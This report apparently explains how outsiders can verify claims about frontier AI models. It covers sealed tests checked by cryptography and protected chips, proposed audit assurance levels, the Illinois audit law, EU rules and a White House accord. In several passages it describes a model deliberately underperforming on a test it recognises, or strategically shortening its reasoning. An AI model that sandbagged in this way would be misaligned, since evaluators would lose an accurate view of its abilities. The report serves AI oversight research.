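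The prototype was slow and expensive because the protected part of Amazon's servers had no graphics chips. It ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at under 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the graphics chip, and the compression probably explains part of the gap. A signed score for a compressed model can therefore understate what the full model can do.

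*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, tested Google DeepMind's private model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions inside a protected H100 chip. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own secret prompts, which tried to get harmful content out of the model. The tests showed that the procedure works with a real company, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model from 2025, so they have not yet shown that it works for the largest models. Those models need many chips at once, and Schnabl and colleagues found in 2025 that protected computing did not support that.

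The protection can also fail. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, interfere with it while it runs, or give it false information about where its data sits in memory. If they obtain the signing key, they can forge attestations. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company being audited may own the building where the chips are. In the Gemini tests, Google's cloud service hosted the hardware that was supposed to keep the questions secret from Google. There is no sign that Google tried to read them, but the owners of the questions had to trust either Google or Nvidia's defenses against Google.

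Song objects more broadly that hardware attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose the model or the test.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the program works properly. A program that always printed "12%" would still get a valid attestation. People on both sides have to read the code, much as inspectors and warhead owners have to examine an information barrier. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which a company publishes its code so that outsiders can compare the code's fingerprint with the one the chip signed.

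Miller also describes an incident from November 2026, in which a security researcher put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and caught somebody using them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, apparently disconnected three of them, including one that uses only protected hardware. This does not show that anyone broke the chips' security, because a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected program.

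### A score of 12% on a sealed test

Suppose an assessor announces that model M scored 12% on sealed test T. The test contains 200 tasks that involve finding software security flaws, and M solved 24. The assessor had decided beforehand that 20% would be a serious warning.

The company publishes M's fingerprint first. The assessor then publishes a fingerprint covering T, the scoring rules, the tools M may use and the 20% threshold. This order means the company could not have trained M on tasks it learned about later. The assessor also could not drop the tasks that M solved, because T was fixed before the run.

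Both sides read the testing program and load their files into a protected chip. The chip signs a statement containing the three fingerprints and the result, 24 out of 200. A reader can check the manufacturer's signature and compare the fingerprints with the published ones. If the assessor retires T two years later, it can release the tasks, and the reader can confirm that they are the originals and judge how hard they were.

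| Part of the claim | What the tools establish | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed M or T | Commitments show this once someone reveals the files or a chip hashes them | Nobody sealed several versions and chose among them |
| M scored 12% on T | A proof of computation or a signed result from the chip | The scoring program, plus the proof software or the chip maker |
| M is the model in use | Proofs or attestations attached to replies | Replies that nobody checks, and internal use |
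| T measures the risk | Nothing, though readers can judge T after its release | The assessor's choice of tasks |
| The assessor tested M at full strength | Commitments and attestations can fix the tools, prompts and number of attempts | No better method exists, and M was not holding back |
| Interviews and documents were honest | Commitments show that nobody edited the records later | Everything the people said or wrote |

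Even the proven part has a margin of error. If M solves 24 of 200 tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 8% to 17%. The company could also run ten sealed tests and announce only the best result. To prevent this, the parties can enter each test in the public log before it starts, so that anyone can see if a result is missing.

Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks FlashProve could be used to check whether the model being served is the one that was tested. But a company can change a model's behavior without touching its weights, for example by adding hidden instructions or a filter. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic invisibly altered the way its Claude Fable model handled some requests about developing frontier AI. After a public outcry, the company began sending such requests to an older model and telling users. A fingerprint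 of Fable's weights alone would not have exposed the earlier change. An attestation can cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and hidden instructions it has approved. A company's internal use of a model is harder to check because no outside customer receives the replies and can ask for proof.

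No proof can show that T measures the right thing. South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical. M could score 12% on finding flaws in old programs but do much better on the new ones that an attacker would target. The assessor could also have sealed 200 badly written tasks that no model could solve, and readers would not find out until the assessor released them.

Whether a test shows M's full strength depends partly on how many attempts M gets. If M has a 12% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts raise its chance of solving the task at least once to 72%. Better tools or more time to reason could also help. Once the assessor opens the commitment to T, readers can see how many attempts M had, but they still need an expert to judge whether an attacker would make more. M might also underperform deliberately, because it recognized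 the test or because the company had trained it to. The proof would still be valid, since M did give those answers. Song lists a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning among the problems FlashProve-Next does not address.

Some statements that assessors now take from documents may eventually become provable. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that two research groups discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing power a company used in training, which METR could not directly verify when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. Interviews are different. If an engineer tells the assessor that nobody trained M to hide its abilities, the assessor can seal the notes so that nobody can change them, but this does not show whether the engineer told the truth.

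## AI audit laws and proposed levels of assurance

Cryptographic proofs help readers only if a company agrees to produce them. A law can force a company to admit auditors, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to pass one for AI safety. The Illinois law does not specify how deeply auditors must look. In January of that year, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale for describing the depth of an audit.

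Under one proposed definition, a third party conducting a frontier AI audit verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing only a company's public chatbot therefore doesn't count as an audit of the company.

The audit should cover the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while staff use an internal version with more permissions and fewer filters. Even if the chatbot is well protected, a thief could copy the model from poorly secured training servers and run it without any safeguards. Findings also go out of date, for example when a company relaxes a filter or gives a model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the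 conditions it depends on and to lapse if those conditions change.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much a reader can rely on an audit's verdict, good or bad. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its chains of thought, some documents and key staff | Most of the company's statements are true |
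| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and nobody has sabotaged it |
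| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, the auditor might spend three weeks on one agent. It would read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge, and have the agent attempt some forbidden actions to see whether anyone noticed. It could then report that it found no failure in that agent's monitoring, but it would have to rely on the company's word that every other agent is monitored too.

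At AAL-2, the auditor could draw 300 sessions at random from the company's records and look for the monitor's output in each. If 2% of recorded sessions had run without monitoring, there would be only about a 1 in 430 chance (0.98^300) that the sample would include none of them. The sample cannot include sessions that nobody recorded. The auditor could also ask engineers in several departments whether they ever switch the monitor off.

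An AAL-3 auditor would look for unrecorded sessions by comparing the company's computing power with its records. If the company had 100,000 chips and its records covered the work of only 97,000, the other 3,000 could be running agents that nobody monitored. The auditor would have the authority to investigate, but would still rely on the meters that measured the chips' work.

At AAL-4, the auditor would not trust the meters either. Chips would produce signed records of the programs they ran, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues call this level of confidence "treaty-grade" because countries that distrust each other might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

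They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought auditors could reach AAL-2 by the middle of 2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including months of work and many interviews. But METR accepted Anthropic's test scores for its unreleased models, whereas AAL-2 auditors are supposed to rely mainly on evidence they gather directly.

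The levels mostly measure an auditor's chance of finding a problem (*d* in the earlier model) and are less informative about the chance that readers hear of it (*r*). Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. From AAL-3 upward, an oversight body would read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

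### Who pays the auditor

The proposed independence rules would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. Auditors and company staff would have to wait before moving from one role to the other. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead one, because a complete ban might leave too few experts.

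An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's fee should never depend on the verdict, but they recognize that an auditor who wants repeat business can still be lenient, as many in Gujarat apparently were. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They do not choose among these options, citing a lack of evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

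Insurers have a financial incentive to judge risks accurately, but only for losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy paid at most $1 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, others would bear 99% of the loss. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

They also propose accrediting auditors, with a basic certificate and further ones for specialties such as biosecurity. Their proposed "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, could also fine auditors and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like a Gujarat backcheck. Several governments could appoint its board members so that no single government controlled it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited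 AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring it.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

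The act requires auditors to be competent and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The act does not require auditors to hold a license or to wait before taking a job with a company they audited.

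The audit tests whether the company complied with the part of the act on managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The company must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and report on each new model. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can pass the audit more easily by promising little, and the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

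The same part of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the company follows its framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, and so could compare the public and private texts, as METR did with Anthropic's August Risk Report. Under the act, an auditor might have to decide whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading. Anthropic could answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the act accepts as a defense.

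The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the methods, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. But the company writes these explanations, and the act gives the auditor no right to comment on them publicly. METR and Apollo negotiated stronger rights in their voluntary contracts.

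State officials also receive the redacted report, so they cannot routinely check what the company removed. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies in officials' possession from public-records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, perhaps during an investigation, but the act does not specify how.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can incur these penalties by skipping the audit, breaking its own framework or making a misleading statement. For any company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

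The act protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to their superiors, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. An employee who wants to correct something the auditor has been told may therefore be safer writing to the attorney general than to the auditor.

### What other governments receive

Illinois based much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar except for the Illinois audit. Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work.

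AI companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After releasing a model, they must give some outside evaluators free access to it and its chains of thought.

| | Outside evaluation | What officials receive | What the public receives |
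|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Annual audit from 2028 | Redacted audit report, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Framework, model reports, redacted audit report |
| California | Voluntary, but companies must disclose how far they used it | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | Framework, model reports, anonymized yearly information on incidents |
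| New York, from 2027 | Voluntary | Registration details, incident reports within 72 hours | Framework, model reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Unredacted company reports, with any available reports from outside evaluators | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce the risk |

Officials in California and New York will know more than the public, but they will read summaries that the companies write. If a company's own tests miss a problem, its summary will leave it out. The same is true of the summaries on internal use that Illinois requires.

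The EU's AI Office is better placed to notice a weak evaluation because it can compare an outsider's findings with the company's full report. But the public must trust the AI Office, much as Americans had to trust the intelligence committees in Congress. Illinois gives the public more information about the audit itself but does not guarantee that anyone outside the company and its auditor will see the redacted parts. A better law would require both publishing the redacted report and sending the full one to a regulator.

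The EU can also impose larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But signing the code is voluntary. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed it by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies that do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading US technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to set up internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls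 were working. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the auditor's reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. A company that falsely claimed to have had an audit might break existing laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that quietly hired a lenient auditor would probably face no penalty. Rugaber and colleagues describe no terms that require a company to publish its auditor's report, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

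Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Their deadlines for standards on internal controls fall in January, so they will choose auditors before they have settled what the auditors will check.

The accord states that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. SB 315 leaves room for this because a company could meet some of the Illinois act's requirements by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal equivalent would have to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a voluntary promise would probably not qualify.

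### Objections to mandatory audits

The accord's timetable illustrates a common objection, that AI auditors have no settled standards to apply. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first phrase comes from accounting and covers how to gather evidence, not how safe a model should be. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, but argue that auditors can start with the company's own promises while the industry develops better criteria. They also discuss a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how companies can stay below it.

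Auditing a company against its own promises still has some value. If a company promises to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, an auditor can find any model it skipped. SB 315 also requires the company to publish its framework and explain any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can see if the framework is vague or has become weaker.

Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organizations employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They suggest training academics, and having large accounting or security firms lead audits with specialists as subcontractors. They also warn that an auditor with little money may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits. They would protect auditors who follow good practice, as long as somebody remains liable for any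 harm. Illinois has given the field until 2028 to grow. That delay seems sensible, because requiring more audits than competent people can perform will lead to bad audits.

Mandatory audits could also turn into box-ticking. If an auditor checks only whether a company ran 50 tests, the company has a reason to choose 50 easy ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, keep their test questions secret, and widen an inquiry when something looks wrong. This makes audits harder to prepare for, but it also makes companies harder to compare and gives them a reason to seek out the auditor with the most lenient methods. Standard contracts might help, and so would having someone other than the company pay the auditor.

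The Illinois lawmakers defended the law mainly by warning against delay. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators also hoped to advance a national standard, which they said the federal government had failed to provide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because the companies operate their models nationwide. This is a fair answer to worries about conflicting state rules, but it does not show how good the audits will be.

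The last objection is that auditors with wide access could leak secrets or become targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises with monitored devices and dividing the most sensitive material among different people. SB 315 lets companies go further and restrict auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing documents.

These precautions protect the company but could also shield a careless auditor from scrutiny. If an Illinois company does not let its auditor take notes, an inspector like those at the PCAOB may later find few working papers to review. A safer rule would require auditors to keep full working papers in a locked archive at the company and give a regulator the right to open it.
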